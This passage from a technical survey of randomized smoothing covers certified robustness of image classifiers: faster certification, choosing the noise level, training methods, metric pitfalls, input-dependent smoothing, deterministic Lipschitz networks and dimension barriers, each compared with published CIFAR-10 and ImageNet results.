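On one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that speed, 500 ImageNet images take about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take about 64 days. Newer hardware is faster, but 100,000 network evaluations per image are still far too many for most live services.

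Many of those evaluations are unnecessary if the defender only wants to know whether an image is robust at one radius chosen in advance. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a share of at least 84.1%. If an image's share is 30%, a handful of draws would be enough to show that it fails. With a fixed n, however, the defender may not look at the results and stop early. The defender also may not add draws if 100,000 are inconclusive, because the first test has already used up α.

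Voráček solves both problems with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every draw, and the probability that any of these intervals misses the true share is at most α. The defender can therefore stop after any draw. One version recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bounds only after 2, 4, 8, 16, … draws and allows error probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12, …, which add up to α.

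The other version uses an imaginary betting game. For each possible share p, a gambler bets on the next label at odds that would be fair if A's share were p. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying one's money by 1/α is at most α, so if the gambler's money grows that much, the defender can rule out p. After H labels of A in t draws, the gambler puts a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of his money on A and the rest on the other labels. The bets don't depend on p, so the same draws can test every p.

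If every draw is labeled A, the gambler rules out all shares up to 84.1% after 55 draws, while the standard procedure would use 100,000. A test with a fixed sample size would need 40, but a defender could safely choose that number only if they knew in advance that every label would be A.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček compared both versions with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then 120,000 draws and divides α equally among the four attempts. The betting version needed an average of 531 draws to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for the earlier method. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The average time per image was between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds.

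The guarantee still holds for each image, so this method gives up very little. The defender learns whether the image passes at the chosen radius, but not the largest radius he could have certified. The running time becomes unpredictable, because an image whose share is very close to the threshold can take an enormous number of draws. A live system therefore needs a limit on draws, after which it abstains. Most of the saving comes from checking only whether the share passes the threshold, which is easier than estimating the share closely. When Voráček instead kept sampling until he knew the share to within an interval of width 0.01, the betting version took almost 200,000 draws per image.

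### Replacing the noisy evaluations with a formula

Lin and colleagues avoid nearly all of the noisy evaluations. Their Laplace-Bridged Smoothing runs the network once on the original image and calculates how its internal features would change if they responded linearly to small changes in the pixels. Under this assumption, Gaussian noise in the image produces approximately Gaussian class scores. A second approximation, the Laplace bridge, turns these into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The method then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often A has the highest probability, and puts the resulting Clopper–Pearson bound into the usual formula for the radius. Drawing these samples takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network.

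The time per image fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one small network. Lin and colleagues measured 24.9 seconds per image on ImageNet for Voráček's betting method.

Lin and colleagues say that the method preserves the formal guarantee, but the confidence bound covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem needs a bound on how often the network itself returns A on noisy images, which may differ from how often A wins among the draws. They prove a limit on the error of the Laplace bridge, but it applies when the class scores vary little, contains a constant that they don't calculate, and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. The linear approximation is meant for small changes, but smoothing noise is large.

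Their results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, and the new method certified 85.4%. An image counts as certified at radius 0 if the right class has a proven majority of the noisy vote. If the two figures are for the same network, the right class has no real majority on most of the images the formula certifies. The higher figure is then evidence against the formula, although Lin and colleagues present it as an improvement in robustness. A user can check this quickly by running the network on a few hundred real noisy copies of some certified images and comparing the vote with the claimed share. Until someone proves a bound on the approximation error, the method's output is better treated as an estimate of the radius than as a certificate.

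### Replacing a guarantee for each image with an average

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep a proven guarantee but weaken what it promises. Their proxy certificate looks at one noisy copy of an image and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ. To choose λ, they collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind that the system will receive, and run the full sampling certificate on each of them at the chosen radius r. Images that pass can't become false approvals. For the rest, they count how many the proxy would approve from one noisy copy, and pick the lowest λ that satisfies

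(1 + number of uncertified images approved) / (number of images + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

Here α is the tolerated rate of false approvals, set to 5%, and is unrelated to the α of 0.001 in CERTIFY. An attacker can raise the chance of approval by shifting the image a distance of up to r. The right-hand side is lower than α to allow for this increase, which the smoothing theorem bounds.

They guarantee that, on average, an attacker can flip the label and still get approval for at most 5% of future images. They guarantee nothing about a particular image, and the rate can be higher for some classes. An attacker who chooses which images to submit could concentrate on the vulnerable ones. The guarantee also fails if the incoming images stop resembling the calibration set.

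On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 network, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, they report these figures:

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Certified and correct | Measured false approvals | Network evaluations per image, including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | each image | 70.1% | 56.1% | – | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | average | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% | 51 |
| Proxy, then sampling if it rejects | average | 72.4% | – | 2.3% | 829 |
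| Deterministic verification, different network | each image | – | 35.0% | – | 1 |

The proxy's approval takes one evaluation, but finding the label by a vote takes another 50. The total number of evaluations therefore falls by a factor of 39, not the 1,950 that the paper also reports for the approval step alone. The combined method certifies 2.3 percentage points more images than ordinary smoothing because it accepts everything that either test accepts. This difference equals the measured rate of false approvals, which apparently counts images that the proxy approved and the full certificate did not, so some of them may be robust. The best deterministic method that Zargarbashi and colleagues cite, a network with about two billion parameters, reached 41.2% at this radius with a guarantee for each image.

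The proxy loses ground quickly as the radius grows. The second column below is the right-hand side of the condition for λ.

| Radius | Permitted approval rate in calibration | Certified by sampling | Certified by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none reported |

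With 500 calibration images, the left-hand side of the condition is at least 1/501, or about 0.2%, so no threshold that approves anything can satisfy the condition at a radius of 0.75. Satisfying it at that radius would require at least about 1,200 images.

The comparison also makes ordinary smoothing appear to need more samples than it does, because every image gets 1,950 draws for its certificate. A radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5 requires a share of only 61%. Once the label is chosen, Voráček's betting method could certify an image with unanimous votes after 19 draws, with a guarantee for that image. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave certificates with early stopping to future work. For small radii, a defender should try sequential sampling before accepting an average guarantee, since the proxy may keep its advantage only on images with close votes.

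## Choosing the noise level: what a certified radius costs in accuracy

To certify a larger radius, a defender usually has to add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet by training classifiers at several noise levels and choosing the best one for each ℓ2 radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Vote share needed |
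|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 97.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 97.7% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 99.9% |

The third row corrects an apparent error in the paper, which gives σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. With 100,000 draws, no image can have a certified radius above 1.91 at that noise level. The 19% certified accuracy must therefore come from a noisier classifier, almost certainly the one with σ = 1.00.

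### Choosing σ for a required radius

Since the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), an image is certified at radius r only if its leading class gets at least Φ(r/σ) of the vote. For a radius of 1.0, the required share is 99.997% at σ = 0.25, 97.7% at σ = 0.5, 84.1% at σ = 1.0 and 69.1% at σ = 2.0. More noise lowers the required share, but the base classifier has to reach it on noisier images. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the defender has to measure it.

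*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports CIFAR-10 figures that isolate the effect of σ, because the pretrained classifier is the same at every noise level. A diffusion model first removes noise from each noisy copy of the image. The table shows certified accuracy with 10,000 draws per image.

| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
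| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 28.6% | 19.3% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |

A defender who needs a radius of 0.5 should choose σ = 0.25 here, but that classifier would be useless if the required radius later rose to 1.0.

The choice can be made in four steps.

1. Fix the required radius r, the number of draws and the lowest acceptable clean accuracy.
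2. Rule out noise levels that are too low. With 100,000 draws, σ must be more than r/3.81; with 10,000, more than r/3.20.
3. Train or adapt a classifier at several levels between this minimum and about r, and measure certified accuracy at r on validation images.
4. Keep the best level that meets the clean-accuracy requirement, and certify the test images at that level only.

In both tables, the best σ is between a third and two-thirds of the radius. That range is a sensible starting point, although both tables cover only a few noise levels.

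The number of noisy copies drawn per image can also affect the choice of σ. At σ = 0.5, an image can be certified at a radius of 1.5 only if the classifier mislabels at most 3 of 10,000 copies. With 100,000 copies, it can mislabel about 100, an error rate more than three times as high. More draws would probably widen the narrow lead of σ = 0.5 over σ = 1.0 at that radius.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable under more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 averages blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. But the same visible change has four times the ℓ2 length in the larger image, so a given radius covers smaller visible changes there. A change of length 1.0 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image moves each value by about 0.7 brightness levels, compared with 4.6 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracies at the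 same ℓ2 radius therefore aren't comparable between CIFAR-10 and a dataset of 224 × 224 images.

### When noise erases a class

Even a perfect base classifier can lose accuracy when it is smoothed. Suppose that a class occupies a band extending 1.0 on either side of an image, and that everything outside the band belongs to another class. The true distance to the boundary is then 1.0. With 100,000 draws, CERTIFY typically gives these radii:

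| σ | Share of the vote | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 68% | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none |

The certified radius is limited by the sampling ceiling at low noise levels and by too many noisy copies falling outside the band at high ones. The band also shrinks under the smoothed classifier, to 93% of its original width at σ = 1.0 and 48% at σ = 1.4. Above about σ = 1.48, the smoothed classifier never predicts the band's class.

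*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect for bounded and cone-shaped regions. Narrower cones vanish at lower noise levels than wider ones. The largest certifiable radius for bounded regions falls as the number of input dimensions rises. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius stopped growing at a noise level between 0.5 and 1.0.

The accuracy loss can therefore differ between classes. A class with a compact decision region loses part of that region to the surrounding classes, whose accuracy may even rise. Overall accuracy can hide these differences, so an evaluator should also report clean and certified accuracy for each class at the chosen σ.

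High noise levels also tend to spread the vote over more classes, so the full radius formula, which includes the runner-up's share, helps especially at larger σ, according to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained without noise gives poor certificates because the noisy copies look unlike its training images. In high dimensions, almost every draw of Gaussian noise has a large norm, so the copies lie far from the original image. Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet falls sharply when the network is trained without noise.

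Cohen and colleagues therefore add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, with the same σ they use for certification, and keep the correct label. One of smoothing's main attractions is that it can certify any existing network in principle, but in practice a defender has to retrain the network or put a denoiser in front of it. Retraining can also lower clean accuracy.

Training on noise improves average accuracy on noisy copies, but an image is certified at a given radius only if its vote share passes a threshold. Raising an image's vote share from 60% to 80% improves the average but doesn't change certified accuracy at a radius of 2σ, which requires a vote share of 97.7%. Two later methods bring the votes closer to unanimity.

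Salman and colleagues proposed adversarial training of the smoothed classifier in 2019. For each training image, the method searches for a small change that lowers the right class's average score over several noisy copies, much like an EOT attack. It then trains the network on noisy copies of the changed image. The certificate is computed the same way as before, and the attack only needs to produce useful training examples.

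Jeong and Shin's consistency training, from 2020, needs no attack. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · E[ KL( f̂(x) ‖ f(x + z) ) ] + η · H( f̂(x) ).

Here f(x + z) is the network's class probabilities for one noisy copy of x, and f̂(x) is their average over the noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far each copy's probabilities are from the average, so the first term penalizes differences between the copies' predictions. The entropy H is high when the average is spread over several classes, so the second term favours an average concentrated on one class. The constants λ and η set the weight of each term.

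Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The average certified radius was 0.56 with ordinary noise training, 0.68 with adversarial training, 0.72 with consistency training, and 0.76, the highest in the comparison, with a later method called CAT-RS. However, they argue that this average is a poor measure of progress.

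### What the average certified radius hides

The average certified radius is the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. It reduces a curve of certified accuracies to one number, but a few very large radii can dominate it.

Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so its votes are unanimous and it is right on half of the images. The other gives the right class 90% of the vote on every image. At α = 0.001, their average radii are:

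| Draws per image | Always the same class | 90% of the vote on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of draws rises. Beyond 200 draws, the useless classifier always ranks higher. With 100,000 draws, its average certified radius is about 1.9, while the other classifier's average can never exceed 1.28.

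This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 100%. Raising one image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average as raising another's from zero to 76%. An image contributes nothing while its correct class has less than half of the vote, so raising that share from 10% to 45% doesn't change the average.

Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher average radii favour easy images. These methods produced more vote shares close to 100% than ordinary noise training, but also more close to zero. Ordinary noise training had the highest clean accuracy, and the others overtook it only at larger radii. As a further test, Sun and colleagues modified ordinary noise training to discard hard images, sample easy ones more often and push their vote shares closer to 100%. This gave the highest average radius then reported on CIFAR-10.

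The specialized training methods can still be useful. A defender who needs a radius of 1.0 may reasonably accept losses on images that could never reach it. But he can judge whether the losses are acceptable only from certified accuracy at 1.0 and clean accuracy, not from the average radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 conference papers on smoothing and found that seven claimed a new record based on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

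They recommend reporting the distribution of the right class's vote shares instead. For a fixed σ, this distribution contains the same information as the full certified-accuracy curve, because certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of images for which that vote share exceeds Φ(r/σ). A report of either should include σ, the number of draws and α.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet with those that Sun, Mao and Vechev report. The two middle columns are for a pretrained classifier with a diffusion denoiser. The last two are for systems that choose σ for each image.

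| ℓ2 radius | 2019, best σ | Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | – | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

Since 2019, certified accuracy has risen by about 15 points at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, but only by about 6 at 2.0. The theorem has not changed, and most of the gain comes from base classifiers that handle noise better. They are also much larger, with about 860 million parameters in the denoiser and classifier together, compared with about 25 million in the ResNet-50 of 2019.

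These may not be the best results available, because the comparison leaves out σ = 0.25, which was the best choice for a radius of 0.5 in 2019. The newer figures are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images and a standard error of about two points.

### A different noise level for each image

Some images tolerate more noise than others, but choosing σ separately for each one invalidates the ordinary certificate, because an attacked image might get a different σ and therefore a different smoothed classifier.

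*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which choosing σ to maximize the radius gives an invalid certified radius of more than 50. One earlier fix stored a region around every image it certified and gave later images in that region the same label, so an image's label could depend on which images had arrived before it.

Sun, Mao and Vechev instead certify the choice of σ itself, using two rounds of smoothing.

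1. An estimator labels noisy copies of the image, but its labels are noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It always uses the same σ for its own noise, at least as large as the largest option. The vote gives a noise level and a radius R₁ within which the choice can't change.
2. The classifier labels new copies at the chosen noise level. The vote gives a class and a radius R₂.
3. The final certified radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂.

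Any image closer than R₁ gets the same σ and therefore the same smoothed classifier. If the image is also closer than R₂, that classifier returns the same class. For example, if R₁ = 0.6 and R₂ = 0.8, the certified radius is 0.6.

Each certificate is allowed a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α. With 10,000 draws, the stricter limit lowers the sampling ceiling only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ. A deployed system must also run both votes to make a prediction.

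To train the estimator, Sun, Mao and Vechev approximate each image's radius at every noise level with 100 draws. They convert each radius R into a target probability proportional to e^R instead of marking only the best level as correct. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets targets of 14%, 71% and 14%, so training strongly penalizes choosing the wrong level. An image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets 32%, 36% and 32%, because all three levels are almost equally good.

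On ImageNet, dual smoothing beat Multiscale, an earlier method that chooses σ for each image, by 4.8 percentage points at a radius of 0.5, 7.0 at 1.0 and 2.8 at 1.5. The paper's abstract gives these as relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%. Dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

Dual smoothing compares less favourably with a fixed noise level. On ImageNet, a single classifier with σ = 0.5 had higher accuracy at every radius up to 1.5, even though the dual system's classifier had extra fine-tuning. But the dual system still certifies 17.0% of images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. The best fixed σ is therefore the better choice for a defender who knows the required radius, while dual smoothing is useful for a system that must offer both small and large radii.

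### Discarding uncertain votes

Discarding noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, and counting votes only among the rest, raises the leading class's share without changing σ. Putting this higher share into the usual formula also gives a larger radius, but the certificate can be false. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why.

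The theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed set of noisy images can change as the input changes. A class's share of the retained copies is a ratio of two such probabilities, and both can change. If a system discards 90% of the copies and labels 90% of the rest as class A, only 9% of all copies are both retained and labelled A.

Their simplest example has a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. The system discards every noisy value between −1 and 1, then labels the rest by sign. At an input of −0.1, the negative class gets 18.4% of all draws and the positive class 13.6%, so the negative class gets 57.6% of the retained draws. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

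Counting discarded copies in the total fixes this. With shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, the full two-class formula gives exactly 0.1. In practice, the defender needs confidence bounds on both shares, but no extra network evaluations. The shortcut is also valid if the retained images form a convex set, meaning that every point on a line between two retained images is retained too. Confidence filters generally don't retain such a set.

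Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 system with σ = 0.25 that keeps a noisy copy only if the network's confidence exceeds 90%. At a radius of 0.5, the shortcut gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%, while the valid calculation gave 32.0% and ordinary smoothing without the filter gave 39.2%. The researchers also searched for counterexamples on 128 images and verified label changes within the shortcut's radius for 12 of them.

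They also derived a second valid method, which gives larger radii for some filters by bounding how much the retained noise varies. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the same format, this method certified 892 correctly at a radius of 0.2. Counting discarded copies in the total certified 725, and ordinary smoothing certified 948. The work therefore provides a valid certificate for systems that already discard copies, but none of these results is a reason to start discarding them.

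### Deterministic certificates

Some networks offer a certificate without any noise. The layers in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) rotate the internal values, shift them to neighbouring positions or take absolute values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that its output can't change by more than the input does.

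With two classes, the sign of the output f(x) determines the label. An attacker must move the output by at least |f(x)| to change its sign, so the certified radius is |f(x)|. With more classes, the network compares the leading class with each rival, and the closest rival determines the radius. The certificate needs one network evaluation and has no failure probability.

The table compares certified accuracy at the same ℓ2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. Certified accuracy can't increase as the radius grows, so two of the smoothing entries use the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 as a lower bound.

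| Dataset and radius | LipNeXt | Smoothing with a denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | 55.8% (92.7%) | at least 57.0% (86.6%) |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | 41.2% (57.0%) | at least 64.4% (74.4%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 22.4% (41.0%) | 52.4% (74.4%) |

On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead on both measures. On CIFAR-10, the two are close at a radius of 0.42, and LipNeXt has the higher clean accuracy. At a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images. From the smoothing figures, we can tell only that σ = 0.25 certifies between 57.0% and 86.6% at that radius. A deterministic network may therefore be the better choice for small radii on small images, particularly if running thousands of evaluations per certificate is impractical.

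LipNeXt also has lower clean accuracy when trained for a larger radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each of the two radii, and the one for radius 1.0 has 16 points lower clean accuracy. The comparison with smoothing isn't fully controlled, because the networks differ in size and training data. The best CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt used extra images generated by a diffusion model, while the smoothing system used pretrained components.

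### Comparison with adversarial training

Papers usually report accuracy under attack for adversarially trained networks and certified accuracy for smoothed ones. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a higher number for the adversarially trained network doesn't prove that it is more robust.

For example, Sitawarin and colleagues measured attacked accuracies of 45% and 47% for two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A change within this limit has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. Dual smoothing certifies 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, so its robust accuracy at the same ℓ∞ limit is at least 8.8%. The true robust accuracies could be 20% for the adversarially trained networks and 30% for smoothing, or 45% and 9%. Newer networks may score higher than these, which come from a 2022 comparison,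 but their attacked accuracies would still be upper bounds on robust accuracy.

The conversion also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because the certificate has to cover every change of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, including large changes to a few pixels that the ℓ∞ attacker can't make. An evaluator who cares about ℓ∞ attacks should therefore run the same kind of attack on both systems, using EOT and a vote over many draws for the smoothed classifier. This gives two upper bounds on robust accuracy under the same threat model, although their ranking may depend on how well each attack works.

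Comparing one model's certified accuracy with another's attacked accuracy can prove which is more robust only when the certified figure is higher. Cohen and colleagues attacked an undefended network with the same architecture as their base classifier, and its accuracy under attack was substantially lower than the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy. A stronger attack could only lower the undefended network's accuracy, so the smoothed classifier was more robust on the test images at the radii compared, apart from the small chance of false certificates.

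## Checking what the certificate leaves out

A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 doesn't cover an attacker who shifts every pixel value by 8 brightness levels or rotates the picture. A certificate can also be valid when the prediction is wrong, and ordinary software faults can make it false.

### Converting between distances

If an attacker can change each of d input values by up to ε, the largest possible change has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change smaller than R/√d. The table applies this to three image sizes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and 255 brightness levels.

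| Images | Input values | ℓ∞ change covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ2 length of 2 levels everywhere | ℓ2 length of 8 levels everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 4.6 levels | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 2.3 levels | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.33 levels | 3.04 | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also covers an ℓ∞ attack limited to 2/255. On ImageNet, the same radius covers an ℓ∞ attack limited to only a third of one pixel level (1/255), which is smaller than any change an attacker can make in an ordinary image file. It still covers a one-level change to any 16,256 of the values, about 11% of them. Covering a one-level change to all of them takes a radius of 1.52, which even the best ImageNet systems in the previous section reached on only about a third of images.

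This explains how Gao and colleagues could attack smoothed ImageNet classifiers successfully without refuting any certificate. Their targeted attacks on Cohen and colleagues' networks at σ = 0.5 succeeded on 40.3% of images with EOT and 34.8% without it. The attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 12.2. No certificate at σ = 0.5 from 100,000 draws exceeds an ℓ2 radius of 1.91, so the attacks could change an image by more than six times the largest certifiable distance.

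A successful attack could contradict a certificate only if its root-mean-square change were below about 1.3 levels, out of the 8 allowed. That would be unusual for PGD, which moves every value at every step. To check, an evaluator can compare the ℓ2 length of each successful change with that image's certified radius.

The 40.3% is still useful to a defender who worries about ℓ∞ attacks. It shows that smoothing at σ = 0.5 gives limited protection at 8/255, and a stronger attack could only raise the figure.

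### The dimension barrier

Several theoretical results suggest that, for large images, a defender won't gain much by looking for noise suited to ℓ∞ attacks instead of converting an ℓ2 radius.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of noise distributions that treat every input value independently and alike. They proved that, for p > 2, the largest ℓp radius anyone can certify with such noise shrinks at least as fast as

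1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For ℓ∞ distance, the limit on the certified radius shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its limit is seven times lower. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so other noise of this type can improve on it by a constant factor at best. Uniform noise from a cube does worse, although it looks like the natural choice for ℓ∞. Its limit shrinks like 1/d, so it is 49 times lower for the larger image.

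*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the barrier to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct label under noise. For inputs of dimension d, no such method can certify a useful share of images at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d, or at ℓ2 radii that grow with d. Blum and colleagues also proved a version of the barrier in 2020.

The half-space from the proof of the smoothing theorem shows where the barrier comes from. Suppose its boundary is tilted so that raising any pixel value moves the image towards it. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the image a distance of ε√d in that direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels there are, so the defender has to raise σ in proportion to √d to certify the same ε. With a 99% vote, certifying an ℓ∞ change of 8 levels takes σ = 0.75 on CIFAR-10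 and σ = 5.2 on a 224 × 224 image, which is about five times the range from black to white.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a related bound by Wu and colleagues for noise that is symmetric about zero. The bound limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the limit is about 5σ for any image size. The 2024 paper describes the limit as diminishing with the dimension, which is true relative to the length of the noise.

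The barrier is less absolute than a σ of 5.2 suggests, because large images contain redundant pixels. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 32 × 32 one and cuts the noise's σ from 5.2 to 0.75. It can't enlarge an ℓ∞ change, because if no pixel changes by more than 8 levels, neither does any average. A defender could therefore shrink the image first and certify the small version, though this loses detail. But the small version is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and on CIFAR-10 dual smoothing certified only 8.8% of images at about the necessary radius.

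### Using more than the vote share

All of these limits assume that the certificate uses only how often the base classifier gives the right label. Such a certificate must hold even for the worst half-space, which a trained network may not resemble at all. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that earlier work obtained larger radii by also using first- or second-order information, such as how fast the vote share changes as the image changes.

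*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the vote under a second noise distribution as well, which might contain only the shorter half of the noise draws. Suppose 90% of copies under the original noise get the right label. In high dimensions, a draw's length is nearly independent of its position along any one direction, so a half-space with the same 90% vote share would also mislabel about 10% of the short draws. If the network labels nearly all of the short draws correctly, it can't be that half-space. The certificate then has to cover only classifiers that match both vote shares, and the worst of these is less vulnerable to perturbation.

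In theory, the gain can be very large. If the network makes no errors at all on the shorter draws, and the dimension is high enough, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

0.02 · σ · √d.

For a 224 × 224 image, this is 7.8σ, about twice what ordinary certification can reach with 100,000 draws. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, or about 2.5 levels at σ = 0.5, which no longer depends on the image size. The proof needs a modified Gaussian distribution that produces short draws more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that ordinary Gaussian noise can't give this rate.

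Sampling can never rule out errors completely. After 50,000 draws without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.015%, and even that small uncertainty quickly removes most of the theoretical growth. In the experiments, each method used 100,000 draws per image, and double sampling split them equally between the two distributions. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, for networks trained on noise in the ordinary way.

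| Dataset | Vote share only | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% |

At a radius of 3.0, or about 2 levels in ℓ∞ distance on ImageNet, the best double-sampling result was 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for the same network without it. These comparisons hold the modified Gaussian noise fixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, combined with strong training and the usual certificate, does equally well or slightly better. Extra information can therefore get around the barrier in principle, but it hasn't yet produced certificates at 8/255 for large photographs. It can also be slow to compute. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, one earlier method that computes many such measurements takes 100 times as long as methods that use only the vote share.

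### Certifying rotation, brightness and blur

Rotating a photograph by 10 degrees changes most of its pixels, so the ℓ2 length of the change is far beyond any radius discussed so far. But a rotation has only one parameter, the angle, and a defender can add noise to that parameter instead of to the pixels. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for more than ten kinds of transformation. Even random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

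The simplest cases are transformations whose amounts add. Brightening an image by b and then by z is the same as brightening it by b + z, provided no pixel value reaches the end of the range. Suppose the defender takes a vote over copies of the image with random brightness shifts drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3. An attacker who shifts the brightness by b only moves the centre of this distribution, so the smoothing theorem applies in one dimension instead of 150,528. With a 90% vote, the certificate covers every brightness shift below 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38, or 98 levels. On a 224 × 224 image, a shift of that size has an ℓ2 length of about 149.

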